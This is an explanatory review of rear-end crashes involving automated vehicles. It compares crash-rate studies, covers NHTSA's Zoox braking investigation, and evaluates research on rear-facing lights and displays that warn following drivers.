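Goodall found that automated vehicles were struck from behind at nearly five times the rate of human-driven vehicles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower. The lower rate is based on only 13 crashes, and the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher). Waymo's vehicles in that study were struck in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes (87%) and hit the other vehicle in two, even though people did not hit them more often than they hit other cars.

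Waymo's newer data contain more crashes, but the 48% drop they show overstates how much less often other people run into its vehicles. Somebody else would have run into the Waymo vehicle in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. If the 87% share also applies to the 88 actual crashes, this happened in about 76 of them, which is only 10% fewer than expected. The share could be different in injury crashes, but most of the improvement probably comes from Waymo's vehicles seldom hitting the car ahead.

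Rear-end crashes also make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes because other types have become so rare. They account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with the roughly 17% that would be expected at human rates. Waymo still has fewer rear-end crashes than expected, so the larger share does not mean that it has a growing rear-end problem.

Goodall's figures and the newer ones can both be right. Goodall counted even very minor contact, much of it with test vehicles that had a safety driver. Human drivers may gently bump into automated vehicles more often than into other cars without causing more police-reported crashes. The technology and where it operates also changed between the two periods.

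### Cities, reporting and inattentive followers

Urban driving explains part of the gap Goodall found. The human rate was 3.6 per million miles overall, 6.6 in urban areas and 7.6 in business and industrial areas. Waymo's test vehicles, which drove mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former automated-taxi company, drove mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. That is far above even the upper limit of 16 for human drivers in urban areas, although Goodall notes that downtown San Francisco may be denser than the places in the comparison data.

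Cars in cities also spend more time stopped, when they can still be hit but add no miles. Goodall found that people hit stationary automated vehicles 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. If the risk per minute stopped were the same for both, the automated vehicles would have had to be stopped about five times as long per mile to produce this difference. That seems like a lot for Mountain View, but Goodall's per-mile rates cannot rule it out.

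Goodall found no significant difference between moving automated vehicles and human-driven ones in how often they were hit from behind in comparable surroundings. He concluded that if the automated vehicles' behavior contributed to these crashes, the problem was more likely when and where they stopped than how hard they braked. Many of the automated vehicles were turning right when they were hit, but there was no human crash rate for that maneuver to compare against. Journalists had reported that automated vehicles came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right on red. A following driver who expects the car ahead to roll through could easily run into one that stops.

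This conclusion depends on combining two different fleets. Waymo's vehicles were stationary in 37 of 47 crashes, but Cruise's were stationary in only 20 of 67. Applying those shares to each company's overall rate gives roughly 2 crashes per million miles for moving Waymo vehicles and 31 for moving Cruise vehicles, compared with about 7 for human drivers in either setting. Unexpected slowing may therefore have been a problem for drivers behind Cruise's vehicles, though San Francisco traffic is again an alternative explanation. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

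Fuller reporting accounts for much of the apparent excess of automated-vehicle crashes in company reports compared with police records. Until June 2025, the federal order covered contact so minor that most people would never have called the police. Teoh and colleagues judged only 53 of 262 front-to-rear crashes, about 20%, to be definitely or possibly reportable. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles changed speed by less than 1 mph. More than half of crashes between ordinary cars are never reported to the police.

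Differences in reporting explain less of Goodall's result, because the instrumented cars recorded crashes whether or not anyone reported them. Researchers may still have missed the lightest contacts, since they found events from sensor readings or from the driver pressing a button.

The rule change will make newer crash data harder to compare with older data. According to NHTSA's description of the current requirements, a company must report a minor crash if its vehicle hit something, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies therefore no longer have to report a light tap from behind, but they must still report one in which their vehicle taps the car in front. As a result, the share of reported crashes in which other drivers hit automated vehicles should fall even if the crashes themselves don't change.

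Inattentive or speeding drivers undoubtedly cause many of these crashes. In the recordings of ordinary vehicles that Markkula and colleagues studied, more than half of the drivers looked back at the road only when the gap was already closing fast. Such drivers also hit human-driven cars, so they raise the crash rate for both groups. They can cause a higher rate for automated vehicles only if those vehicles spend more time in their way, for example by stopping more often, or if drivers pay less attention when following one. None of these comparisons measured the following driver's attention or speed.

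Operators write the crash accounts themselves, so the accounts are not neutral evidence on this point. When Jang used a language model to classify them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only where the vehicles touched. For the main comparison of which vehicle hit the other, Jang relied instead on the contact areas, which were recorded separately.

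### Stopped at a red light or stopped without warning

A crash with a vehicle that brakes on a clear road is much better evidence of unpredictability than a crash with a car that has been waiting at a red light for ten seconds. In the second case, the light is visible, the brake lights are on and the car is not moving, so the following driver has not misjudged what it was about to do. The usual crash categories do not separate the two cases cleanly.

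In Wiacek's data, driverless vehicles were stationary before 78% of the crashes in which they were hit from behind and decelerating before only 9%. For vehicles with a safety driver on board and the automated system engaged, the figures were 68% and 17%. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) likewise found more rear-end crashes with a stopped leading vehicle (105) than with a decelerating one (35). In another 38, the following vehicle was making its own maneuver, which suggests a cause other than misread braking.

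A stationary vehicle was not necessarily waiting at a light. Wiacek's analysts also recorded why each automated vehicle had stopped or slowed, using categories such as red lights, traffic jams, stop signs and yielding. No category accounted for more than 39% of crashes, with or without a safety driver, so red lights explain a minority at most. The Waymo taxi that stopped after the light turned green was also stationary, though its stop probably surprised the pickup's driver.

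A vehicle that brakes hard can also be hit after it has stopped. In the earlier example of a driver who hesitated for 1.7 seconds, the automated vehicle had been stationary for about half a second when the following car hit it. A crash report could correctly describe it as stopped, even though the events leading to the collision began when it braked.

Jang tested the idea that abrupt braking leads people to hit automated vehicles. In more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were stationary in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. Jang saw no sign of the braking effect, because the driverless vehicles were not stationary more often than the human-driven ones.

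Among the vehicles that were hit, 48% of the automated ones were moving at impact, compared with 35% of the human-driven ones. Unexpected braking could produce this difference if drivers hit automated vehicles that were still slowing down. But the figures do not prove that braking was to blame, since a moving vehicle may have been accelerating or traveling at a steady speed. To find out, investigators would need to know how hard the vehicle braked, how long it had been stopped, and whether a human driver would have stopped there.

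### Zoox and unexpected braking

NHTSA had better evidence in its investigation of Amazon's Zoox because it could examine the braking itself. It opened the investigation in May 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Both vehicles were Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's system, and both riders had minor injuries.

Zoox gave investigators data on hard braking that its system had commanded, selected by deceleration rate and other thresholds. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, NHTSA's term for a group that includes motorcyclists and cyclists. One of the four did not have to appear in the federal crash reports, so a search of those reports alone would have missed it.

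Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 because they could brake hard unexpectedly. According to NHTSA (2025), this could happen when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. In the recall filing, Zoox acknowledged that its system may have been overcautious or wrongly anticipated a collision. Zoox had already updated the vehicles' software by November 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation after the company presented data indicating that the update had solved the problem.

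The four collisions among 258 Zoox vehicles show that unnecessary braking can contribute to a rear-end crash, which the larger datasets could not establish. The investigation gives no mileage and has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it whether people hit Zoox vehicles more often than other cars.

A driver who sees the cyclist may understand why the vehicle is braking near the crosswalk, even if they would not have braked themselves. Braking is harder to anticipate when the following driver or rider triggers it. In San Francisco on April 28, 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. Zoox reported that its software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard. The federal report, reprinted by Platform Aeronaut, gives the vehicle's speed as 7 mph and adds that its operator then disengaged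 the system before the motorcycle hit the right side of the rear bumper. The rider could not have predicted the braking from the vehicle's earlier movement, because the rider's own approach had triggered it.

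## Showing that the vehicle is handing over control or stopping because of a fault

The Zoox software commanded the braking only when the motorcycle was already close, so a display could hardly have warned the rider in time. A takeover request from a Level 3 system gives more notice, because the vehicle may drive on unchanged for ten seconds afterwards, which is long enough for a rear light to warn the driver behind as well. A vehicle that stops because of a fault may give less notice, but it can still show that the stop is unusual.

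Researchers have tested displays for handovers in a simulator, where people drove behind an automated vehicle. In tests of displays for fault stops, most participants watched videos and rated what they saw.

### The stages of a handover

A marker light reveals little about which stage a handover has reached:

| Stage | What is happening inside | Marker light | What the vehicle may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
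| Automated driving | The user may be reading or eating | On | Continue as before |
| Request to intervene | A warning sounds and the user looks up | On | Continue, then change hands or begin to stop |
| User takes over | The user is driving but not yet steadily | Off | Drift, brake late or change speed |
| Nobody responds | The system starts a minimal risk maneuver | On | Brake, possibly to a stop in the lane |

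A following driver who sees the light go out might relax just as the car ahead becomes less predictable, because its user is still regaining control. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that users generally take about 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request and then 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control. Their 2026 paper gives 25 to 30 seconds for regaining stable control. The two papers would agree if the 35 to 40 seconds were counted from the request. Even then, an automated vehicle traveling at 20 m/s would cover at least 700 meters between the request and stable control.

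### Cyan and orange light bars

*An eHMI Presenting Request-to-Intervene and Takeover Status of Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Liu, Kuge and colleagues, 2026) proposes cyan and orange light bars on the outside of the vehicle to show that the system has asked the driver to take over and how the takeover is progressing. The bars distinguish stages that would look the same if the vehicle used a marker light.

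Forty people aged 22 to 24 tested the display in a driving simulator with three 55-inch screens. They drove an ordinary car with an automatic gearbox behind a Level 3 vehicle that had no display, a light showing only that the system was on, or the full display. With each version, they experienced a normal takeover and a scenario in which the automated vehicle had an accident.

Every participant drove in all the conditions, which controlled for the large differences in habitual headway between people. The status-only light resembled a marker light, so any advantage of the full display over it had to come from something other than recognizing the vehicle as automated.

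Participants found the automated vehicle's intention easier to understand and its behavior easier to predict with the full display than with either alternative. They were also more satisfied with the amount of information, hesitated less and felt more confident. Questionnaire results like these are usual for a new display, but in this experiment the drivers also increased their headway sooner, and by more, after the request.

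Liu and colleagues measured this response as the area under the time headway curve over the first 5 and the first 10 seconds after the request. The area is larger if a driver drops back further or starts doing so earlier.

Suppose an automated vehicle and the vehicle following it are both traveling at 20 m/s, 30 meters apart, when the automated system issues a takeover request. The automated vehicle keeps its speed, while the following driver eases off the accelerator and slows at 0.5 m/s².

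| Following driver | Headway after 5 s | Headway after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Eases off after 2 seconds | 1.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Eases off at once | 2.1 s | 3.7 s |

Now suppose that nobody in the automated vehicle responds, and at the ten-second mark it starts braking at 4 m/s². A following driver who has not eased off and brakes equally hard must react within 1.5 seconds. The driver who eased off at once is now 55 meters behind, traveling at 15 m/s, and has 5.1 seconds to react, which is enough even for someone who is glancing at the mirror when the braking starts.

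Unlike a better brake light, a warning before the vehicle brakes turns sudden uncertainty into longer-lasting uncertainty, which gives the following driver time to choose a bigger gap. The driver does not have to understand exactly what the vehicle will do, or react any faster when it brakes.

However, dropping back is unnecessary in a normal takeover, where there is no emergency. A driver who eases off for ten seconds slows from 72 to 54 km/h, and everyone behind must slow down too. This is acceptable if takeover requests are rare, but less so on a busy motorway where many vehicles reach the same roadworks and hand over control at the same place.

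The experiment may also have made handovers seem more dangerous than they are. If participants saw both scenarios equally often, half of the handovers ended in an accident. On real roads, a driver might see hundreds of handovers without an accident and stop reacting to the orange light. A single-session study cannot show how quickly that would happen.

### What a 76.8% cut in the odds means

In the accident scenario, the full display reduced the odds that the following car would also have an accident by 76.8%, compared with no display. It is easy to read this as a 76.8% cut in risk, but odds and risk are different quantities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

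odds = risk ÷ (1 − risk)

A cut of 76.8% leaves 23.2% of the original odds. To find the new risk, multiply the original odds by 0.232 and convert the result back:

new risk = new odds ÷ (1 + new odds)

If half of the drivers following an automated vehicle would crash without the display, the odds of a crash are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The display lowers the odds to 0.232, which corresponds to a crash risk of 0.232 ÷ 1.232, or about 19%.

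| Risk without the display | Odds without it | Odds with it | Risk with it | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.026 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.232 | 19% | 62% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.928 | 48% | 40% |

The two percentages are nearly the same when accidents are rare. When accidents are common, as they may well be in a scenario designed to endanger the following driver, the cut in risk is noticeably smaller, though still large in every row of the table.

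The estimate of 76.8% is also less precise than it looks. Liu and colleagues recruited 40 participants, more than the 28 they had calculated would be enough for their design, but an accident is a yes-or-no outcome and carries less information than a headway measured throughout a drive. Suppose each of the 40 drivers faced the accident scenario once with each display and once without, and half of them crashed without a display. Accidents would then have fallen from 20 to 7 or 8. By a rough calculation that treats the drives as independent, the true reduction in the odds of an accident could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 92%.

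Comparing the display with no display does not show how much of the benefit came from the takeover information, because a status-only light might also prevent some accidents by reminding drivers that the vehicle ahead is unusual. For a carmaker that already plans to fit a marker light, the useful figure would be the reduction in accidents compared with that light.

The percentage applies only once the automated vehicle has had an accident, so it also does not measure how many crashes the display would prevent on the road. Suppose the automated vehicle has an accident after 1 in 1,000 requests, and half of these accidents would involve the following car without the display. Over 10,000 requests, the display would reduce the number of following cars involved from five to about two. The benefit to traffic as a whole depends heavily on how often handovers go wrong, which a simulator study cannot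 establish.

### Did better awareness prevent the accidents?

Liu and colleagues used an exploratory path analysis to examine why the display helped. A path analysis uses linked regressions to estimate how well the data fit a proposed chain of causes. In their proposed chain, the display improved drivers' situation awareness, so they responded defensively earlier and had fewer accidents.

The display's effect through awareness is its effect on awareness multiplied by the change in response associated with each point of awareness. For example, if the display raised awareness by 1 point on a scale, and each extra point was associated with easing off 0.3 seconds sooner, the effect through awareness would be 0.3 seconds. If the display's total effect was 0.5 seconds, the other 0.2 seconds would have come about in some other way.

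The analysis suggested that awareness and earlier responses might explain the safety benefit. This fits Endsley's theory, and understanding probably plays some part. But the researchers controlled only which display appeared, not whether participants understood the handover, so the links between awareness, earlier responses and safety are correlations.

Other explanations would also fit the data. An orange light could work as a simple alarm, making people slow down before they have thought about what it means. Attentive participants might both notice the light and drive more carefully, without one causing the other. The participants also rated their own understanding, and avoiding the accident may have raised those ratings.

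To separate these explanations, researchers could tell half of the participants what the orange bars mean and leave the other half to guess. If both groups dropped back equally, the light would be working mainly as an alarm. Researchers could also ask SAGAT questions shortly after the request.

A carmaker's design depends on whether the light works as an alarm or by helping drivers understand the situation. An alarm needs to be bright and rare, while a light that works through understanding needs a meaning drivers can learn, and it will help less the first time a driver sees one. The accident result does not depend on the path analysis, because the researchers varied the display directly.

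### Gentle braking looks like a planned stop

If nobody takes over, or a fault leaves no time to request a takeover, the following driver has to interpret the vehicle's stop. How the vehicle brakes might help them do so. Hub and colleagues tested this with 102 people aged 19 to 82 in the first of two online studies.

Participants watched videos from the driver's seat of a car following an automated shuttle at 30 km/h with a 2-second headway. The shuttle moved toward the curb and stopped, with no bus stop or waiting passenger in sight. Each participant watched it brake at 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 m/s². One third of the participants saw only brake lights, one third saw brake lights and an indicator, and one third saw brake lights and hazard lights.

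| Average rating | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior was understandable and predictable (1–6) | 4.68 | 3.84 | 3.71 |
| It was clear how to adjust one's own driving (1–6) | 5.29 | 4.88 | 4.86 |
| The stop felt critical (1–7) | 2.06 | 3.15 | 3.47 |
| It was likely a scheduled stop (1–7) | 5.18 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| It was likely an emergency stop (1–7) | 2.48 | 3.66 | 3.72 |

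Participants found the gentlest braking easiest to understand, but they took it for a scheduled stop. If the shuttle had been stopping because of a fault, they would have made the same mistake as the driver behind the failed taxi at the curb, and a high rating for "understanding" would not have revealed it.

Hub and colleagues concluded that braking at 2.0 m/s² suited a minimal risk maneuver. It looked less like a scheduled stop than gentle braking did, and even harder braking did not significantly change any measure. The ratings do not support their claim that such braking clearly signals an emergency stop. At 2.0 m/s², participants still thought a scheduled stop (3.99) about as likely as an emergency (3.66).

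That doubt may still be useful, as in the example of the taxi's warning light. But using harder braking as a signal also gives the following driver less time. From 30 km/h, the shuttle needed 8.3 seconds to stop at 1.0 m/s² and only 4.2 seconds at 2.0 m/s².

The difference in time may explain part of the result. In the gentle version, participants had twice as long to watch the brake lights and the movement toward the curb. They rated the shuttle's lights as more helpful in that version (4.96 compared with 4.25 out of 6), although the lights were the same. The car they were supposedly driving also copied the shuttle's braking one second later, so they may have disliked the harder stops because their own car braked harder.

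Participants understood the shuttle's behavior better with an indicator (rated 4.59) than with hazard lights (3.92) or neither (3.72). However, the lights had no significant effect on whether people thought the stop was scheduled or an emergency. The result for the emergency rating was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061), and with 34 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

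### Six combinations of lights

In their second study, Hub and colleagues kept the braking at 2.0 m/s² and varied only the lights. Ninety-seven people aged 18 to 77 saw all six combinations in random order. The new parts were a cyan band of LEDs around the shuttle, which glowed steadily while it drove and pulsed slowly while it braked, and a rear display showing the German road sign for a general danger.

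| Lights in addition to the brake lights | Understandable (1–6) | Felt informed (1–7) | Felt critical (1–7) | Participants who chose it as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None until stopped, then hazard lights | 2.83 | 3.08 | 4.35 | 1 |
| Indicator, then hazard lights once stopped | 4.14 | 5.01 | 2.77 | 31 |
| Hazard lights throughout | 3.78 | 4.43 | 3.14 | 8 |
| Hazard lights throughout, light band | 4.05 | 4.78 | 2.98 | 8 |
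| Hazard lights throughout, warning symbol | 4.63 | 5.67 | 2.48 | 30 |
| Hazard lights throughout, light band, warning symbol | 4.76 | 5.72 | 2.35 | 19 |

Adding the warning symbol to the hazard lights raised the rating for understanding by 0.85 points. Adding the light band instead of the symbol raised it by 0.27 points, which was not significant, and adding both made no significant difference compared with adding the symbol alone. Nearly all of the gain in understanding in this study therefore came from the symbol, although Hub and colleagues recommend new kinds of external display in general.

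The band did make the shuttle seem more interesting and modern. On a scale from −3 to +3 for such qualities, the average rose from −0.86 with hazard lights alone to 0.34 with the band. This appeal may help to explain why 51 of the 97 participants ranked the combination with everything first, although only 19 chose it as the one sufficient to judge the situation.

The symbol had an advantage because drivers already know it from road signs. The pulsing of the band was a new code, and at one pulse every two seconds, participants saw only about two pulses during a stop from 30 km/h. Drivers who saw the band every day might come to find it more useful.

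An earlier virtual-reality study from the German Aerospace Center, *Communicating Issues in Automated Driving to Surrounding Traffic* (Schindler, Herbig and colleagues, 2020), was more favorable to light bands. It combined a light band around the vehicle with particular movements to announce a minimal risk maneuver. The preliminary results suggested that an external display was useful and informative. With ten participants, the study could test whether the idea was promising but could not reliably rank designs.

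The second study by Hub and colleagues has a more serious limitation because participants knew in advance that the shuttle would stop. The researchers explained the light band and the symbol beforehand, told participants that the shuttle was about to make a "safety stop", and asked them to take this into account in their ratings. On a real street, a following driver would have to work out from the lights that something was wrong.

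Participants already knew the shuttle's condition, which probably favored the indicator. They only needed to know where the shuttle would go, and an indicator shows this while hazard lights do not. A driver who has not heard about a safety stop would see an indicator, brake lights and a vehicle moving to the curb, just as at a drop-off. The hazard lights would come on only after the vehicle had stopped.

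None of the six combinations paired the indicator with the warning symbol. The symbol could have shown that something was wrong, while the indicator showed where the shuttle was going. Hazard lights normally flash the indicators on both sides at once, so a vehicle that uses them throughout can't use its indicators to show direction. Based on these results, a symbol with an indicator seems the most promising design to test next.

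### When the hazard lights have to come on

German law requires hazard lights only once the vehicle has stopped, but United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires the vehicle to turn them on when the minimal risk maneuver starts.

The later signal warns people who approach the stationary vehicle from farther back, but it comes after the most dangerous part for the driver directly behind, who has already had to brake. Participants in the second study gave by far their lowest ratings to the version with only brake lights during the maneuver and hazard lights after it.

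Hub and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the indicator during braking and hazard lights only at the end, because participants rated this higher for understanding than continuous hazard lights (4.14 compared with 3.78). They acknowledge that participants ranked continuous hazard lights higher for preference. Their recommendation makes sense for a vehicle that can reach the curb, but if the vehicle has to stop in its lane, the indicator would wrongly signal a move to the side, and hazard lights from the start would be the better of the two options.

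Hazard lights are vague. German traffic rules allow drivers to use them when their vehicle endangers others or when they want to warn of a danger, so a following driver cannot tell whether the danger is the vehicle itself or something farther ahead. But the lights still signal caution, and every car has them.

Their simplicity could also matter when the fault is severe. Karakaya explains that a minimal risk maneuver requires a working automated driving system. In a rare catastrophic failure, a separate function of the vehicle has to stop it. An external display that depends on the automated driving system might fail with it, so the basic warning should not depend on the same computer.

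### Countdowns to a stop

A display could also show how soon the vehicle will stop. Researchers at Chemnitz University of Technology developed countdown displays for the backs of automated shuttles, which often travel below 20 km/h and stop where following drivers do not expect them to. In *Effects of Rearward Displays in Highly Automated Shuttles on Following Traffic*, Hess, Hensch and colleagues showed 122 people videos of following such a shuttle at 18 km/h. The display counted down either the time or the distance to the next stop.

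On a scale from 0 to 5, participants gave the time countdown an average of 3.16 and the distance countdown 3.17, compared with 2.07 for no countdown. They preferred displays that changed often:

| Time between updates | Distance the shuttle covers in that time | Average preference (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m | 3.42 |
| 2 seconds | 10 m | 3.40 |
| 5 seconds | 25 m | 3.16 |
| 10 seconds | 50 m | 2.68 |

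Updates every second and every two seconds worked almost equally well. Hess and colleagues recommend further work on the update rate, partly because a number that keeps changing could overload drivers in real traffic.

A countdown gives following drivers the information that most directly affects their braking, because it announces a stop before the shuttle slows. But the shuttle can only count down to a planned stop, such as the next one on its schedule, and a sensor may fail without warning.

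An unanswered request to intervene falls between the two, because the system can calculate when the maneuver will begin if nobody responds. A display could count down those ten seconds, but in most cases somebody will probably respond and the countdown will end without a stop.

The user may cancel a minimal risk maneuver even after it has started. Karakaya describes an early German scheme for classifying automation in which the user can do this by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a switch. Karakaya found that people often wanted a different maneuver from the one the vehicle carried out, and that this was the main reason they intervened. If the user intervenes, a driver behind who has started to pull out around the stopping vehicle could find it moving off again, so a display that announces a stop has to change as soon as the user takes over.

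The same group later studied how a shuttle can signal that it is about to leave a bus stop. In *Effects of rearward countdown timers at highly automated shuttle buses*, Hess, Hensch and colleagues (2026) asked 148 people to imagine themselves as drivers behind a waiting shuttle and as pedestrians walking toward it. The shuttle announced its departure either conventionally, mainly with indicators, or with a countdown and either text or an icon. Participants preferred the countdown, especially with text. As following drivers, they said they would start overtaking earlier and leave larger time gaps.

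This task is closer to driving than giving a rating is, because participants had to say when they would go. A driver behind a broken-down vehicle wants to know whether to wait, but a vehicle with a fault usually has no departure time to count down to. A text such as "Not continuing" might be enough, but none of these countdown studies tested a message like that.

### Driving measured and videos rated

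The handover experiment provides stronger evidence about safety because the participants drove. They could have an accident if they responded late, and the display changed both how much room they left and how often they had accidents. In the videos of Hub and colleagues, the following car always braked one second after the shuttle, so those studies could not detect whether the lights would make drivers brake sooner or keep farther back.

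Better ratings do not guarantee better driving, because awareness and performance are only moderately linked. A rise of 0.85 points on a six-point scale cannot be converted into meters or seconds. The symbol might lead drivers to brake sooner or to spend an extra second looking at it.

Using videos, however, allowed Hub and colleagues to compare six combinations and to include people in their seventies, while everyone in the handover experiment was between 22 and 24. Older drivers may need more time to recognize an unfamiliar light, and people in their early twenties have had only a few years to learn how ordinary cars behave. Online studies are a sensible way to discard weak designs before testing the rest in a simulator.

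The signals also appeared at different times. Liu and colleagues' display could respond to a request that came before any change in the vehicle's movement, while the lights in the fault-stop videos came on with the brakes. Because of this difference, the studies do not show that light bars work better than light bands. A band that changed several seconds before a stop might be far more useful than one that starts pulsing when the brake lights come on. Hub and colleagues recommend testing the timing.

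Studies of minimal risk maneuvers can also measure how people drive. In *Changing the Perspective*, Karakaya and Bengler (2023) assessed three of these maneuvers from two positions in the surrounding traffic. They evaluated each person's driving performance and controllability, meaning whether the other drivers could handle the situation safely. Adding displays to an experiment of this kind would show whether the warning symbol improves anything besides ratings.

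Such an experiment should also mix fault stops with ordinary ones, since a display is of little use if drivers understand it only when they expect a fault. Schmidt (2026) presented a user study by the lighting supplier Forvia, conducted in Lippstadt, Germany, that covered rear displays in three situations: a pedestrian crossing, a stop at a virtual bus stop and a minimal risk maneuver. The study, which was under way at the time, examined what makes following drivers accept the displays. To find out whether drivers also understand the displays, researchers would have to ask them which of the three stops they are seeing and count the wrong answers.

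## Showing why the vehicle is slowing: information about the road ahead of it

An automated vehicle that is working properly may brake for a cyclist, a queue or a dog that it hides from the driver behind. Because the vehicle has detected the obstacle, a rear display could show that driver some of the missing information.

### How much the vehicle ahead hides

Suppose the automated vehicle is 1.8 meters wide and the following driver is 30 meters behind it. If we ignore the vehicle's length, it hides a strip 3.6 meters wide, about a full lane, 30 meters ahead of it. If the driver closes to 10 meters, the hidden strip there widens to 7.2 meters, or two lanes. Drivers who follow closely therefore see the least of what might make the vehicle brake, and they also have the least time to react. They can sometimes see through the windows of a low car, but not through a van.

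Large vehicles can also hide traffic lights from drivers of small cars behind them. According to *An improved car-following model considering visual occlusion in heterogeneous traffic*, these drivers can then rely only on the large vehicle's movements, which increases the risk of a collision.

A blocked view also reduces the time a driver has to react. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *HMI Design for Chain-Braking Event Based on V2V Communication*, used a scenario with three cars traveling at 15 m/s, 20 meters apart. The first car brakes gently, and the second starts braking two seconds later. During those two seconds, the third driver sees only a car driving normally. If the third driver never brakes, they will hit the second car eight seconds after the first began to slow, so a quarter of the available time passes before they can see any braking.

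### Four displays on the back of an SUV

In *Optimizing Followers’ Car-Following Behaviors using Rear-Facing eHMIs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues tested whether a rear display could give drivers that time back. Thirty people each drove the last of three cars along 2.6 km of public road with little traffic and a 60 km/h speed limit. Two experimenters drove the other cars. The middle car was an SUV large enough to hide the front car, with a 64 cm wide LED screen on the back.

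The front car braked four times per drive, from about 8 or 16 m/s, decelerating at about 1.5 or 4.5 m/s². For safety, it slowed to 2 m/s instead of stopping. Each participant drove once with a blank screen and once with each of four displays, in a varied order, which gave 150 drives and 600 braking events. A sensor on the front car's brake pedal and a camera pointed at the participant's foot recorded when each driver braked.

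Every display turned partly red when the front car braked. They differed in what else they showed:

| Display | What it showed | Braking response compared with a blank screen | Minimum time to collision compared with a blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake icon | A car that turned red | 1.27 s sooner (0.82 to 1.73) | 1.61 times as long (1.38 to 1.92) |
| Distance | Three triangles, spaced like the three cars | 0.70 s sooner (0.25 to 1.15) | 1.23 times as long (1.04 to 1.46) |
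| Headway | A car that grew as the SUV's headway shrank, with circles marking 2 seconds and 1 second | No significant difference | 1.37 times as long (1.16 to 1.63) |
| Live video | The view from the SUV's windshield | 0.70 s sooner (0.25 to 1.15) | 1.36 times as long (1.15 to 1.61) |

The figures in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. Minimum time to collision is the shortest time to collision between the participant's car and the SUV during a braking event.

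Response time ran from when the front car's driver pressed the brake to when the participant did, so it included the SUV driver's own delay. The average over all conditions was 2.0 seconds. The differences between conditions imply averages of roughly 2.6 seconds with the blank screen and 1.3 seconds with the brake icon. The icon let participants start responding earlier because they no longer had to wait for the SUV to slow down, so the shorter time does not necessarily mean they reacted more quickly.

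At 16 m/s, a car covers 20 meters in 1.27 seconds. A driver who would have come within 1.5 seconds of a collision behind a vehicle with a blank screen would have had about 2.4 seconds behind one showing the brake icon.

The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because an earlier analysis of the same experiment gave smaller figures. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EHMI on the Rear of Leading Vehicle* that the brake icon and the distance display each cut response time by 0.61 seconds, and the video cut it by 0.65 seconds. Only the brake icon and the distance display significantly lengthened the minimum time to collision. The later analysis discarded 63 response times as unrelated to the front car's braking, compared with 18 in the earlier one, and also accounted for that car's speed. The brake icon improved both measures in both analyses, but in the earlier one it did not make people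 brake sooner than the distance display or the video did.

### Gaze, workload and following distance

Participants looked around less when the screen showed live video. Their gaze spread about a fifth less horizontally and a third less vertically than the averages for the whole experiment. Gu and colleagues think this could be dangerous, because earlier research links a narrow scanning area to inexperience and to more crashes. The video may show the driver a hazard ahead of the SUV but make them slower to notice a child at the roadside.

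None of the displays changed how demanding participants found the drive, and average pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not change either. Pupil size fluctuated less with the headway display and the video, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower stress.

Participants also did not use up the extra time by following more closely. Between braking events, they kept an average headway of 2.2 seconds, measured from front bumper to front bumper, whatever the screen showed.

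Each participant spent only one short drive with each display, though, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too little time for people to adjust to a new level of risk. They also suggest that the screen may have been hard to read at normal following distances. In a related field study described below, one driver said the brake icon had made it possible to follow more closely. A driver who used the whole 1.27 seconds to follow more closely would reduce their headway from 2.2 seconds to 0.9 seconds.

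### Why the simplest display did best

Gu and colleagues give two reasons for the brake icon's success. The first is that people could act on it without working anything out. They cite the Hick–Hyman law, according to which the time needed to choose a response grows with the number of alternatives. For *n* equally likely alternatives:

decision time = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the person and the task. An icon that is either red or not has two states, so the logarithm is 1. If a driver distinguishes eight sizes of a growing icon, the logarithm is 3. A driver could ignore the sizes and watch only for red, but it is hard to ignore something that keeps moving.

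The second reason involves evidence accumulation, in which drivers brake once their belief about the traffic ahead passes a threshold. When the screen is blank, the driver's only evidence about the front car is how the SUV moves. This evidence arrives late, and it is ambiguous because the SUV might be slowing for another reason. The icon gives the driver evidence as soon as the front car brakes, so the driver's belief reaches the threshold sooner.

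This explains why a display helps, but not why an icon should work better than a video that also shows the front car. The icon would have to provide stronger evidence per second, perhaps because a large red shape is clearer than a small moving picture. The researchers did not fit an accumulation model to their data, and drivers who had learned to brake at anything red would have produced much the same result.

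The headway display's effect is harder to explain, because participants braked no sooner with it but still kept a longer minimum time to collision. In their earlier analysis, Gu and colleagues suggested that the red was hard to see because the icon was small whenever the SUV had plenty of room. In the later one, they suggest that drivers noticed the front car braking, got ready, and then waited for the icon to cross one of the warning circles.

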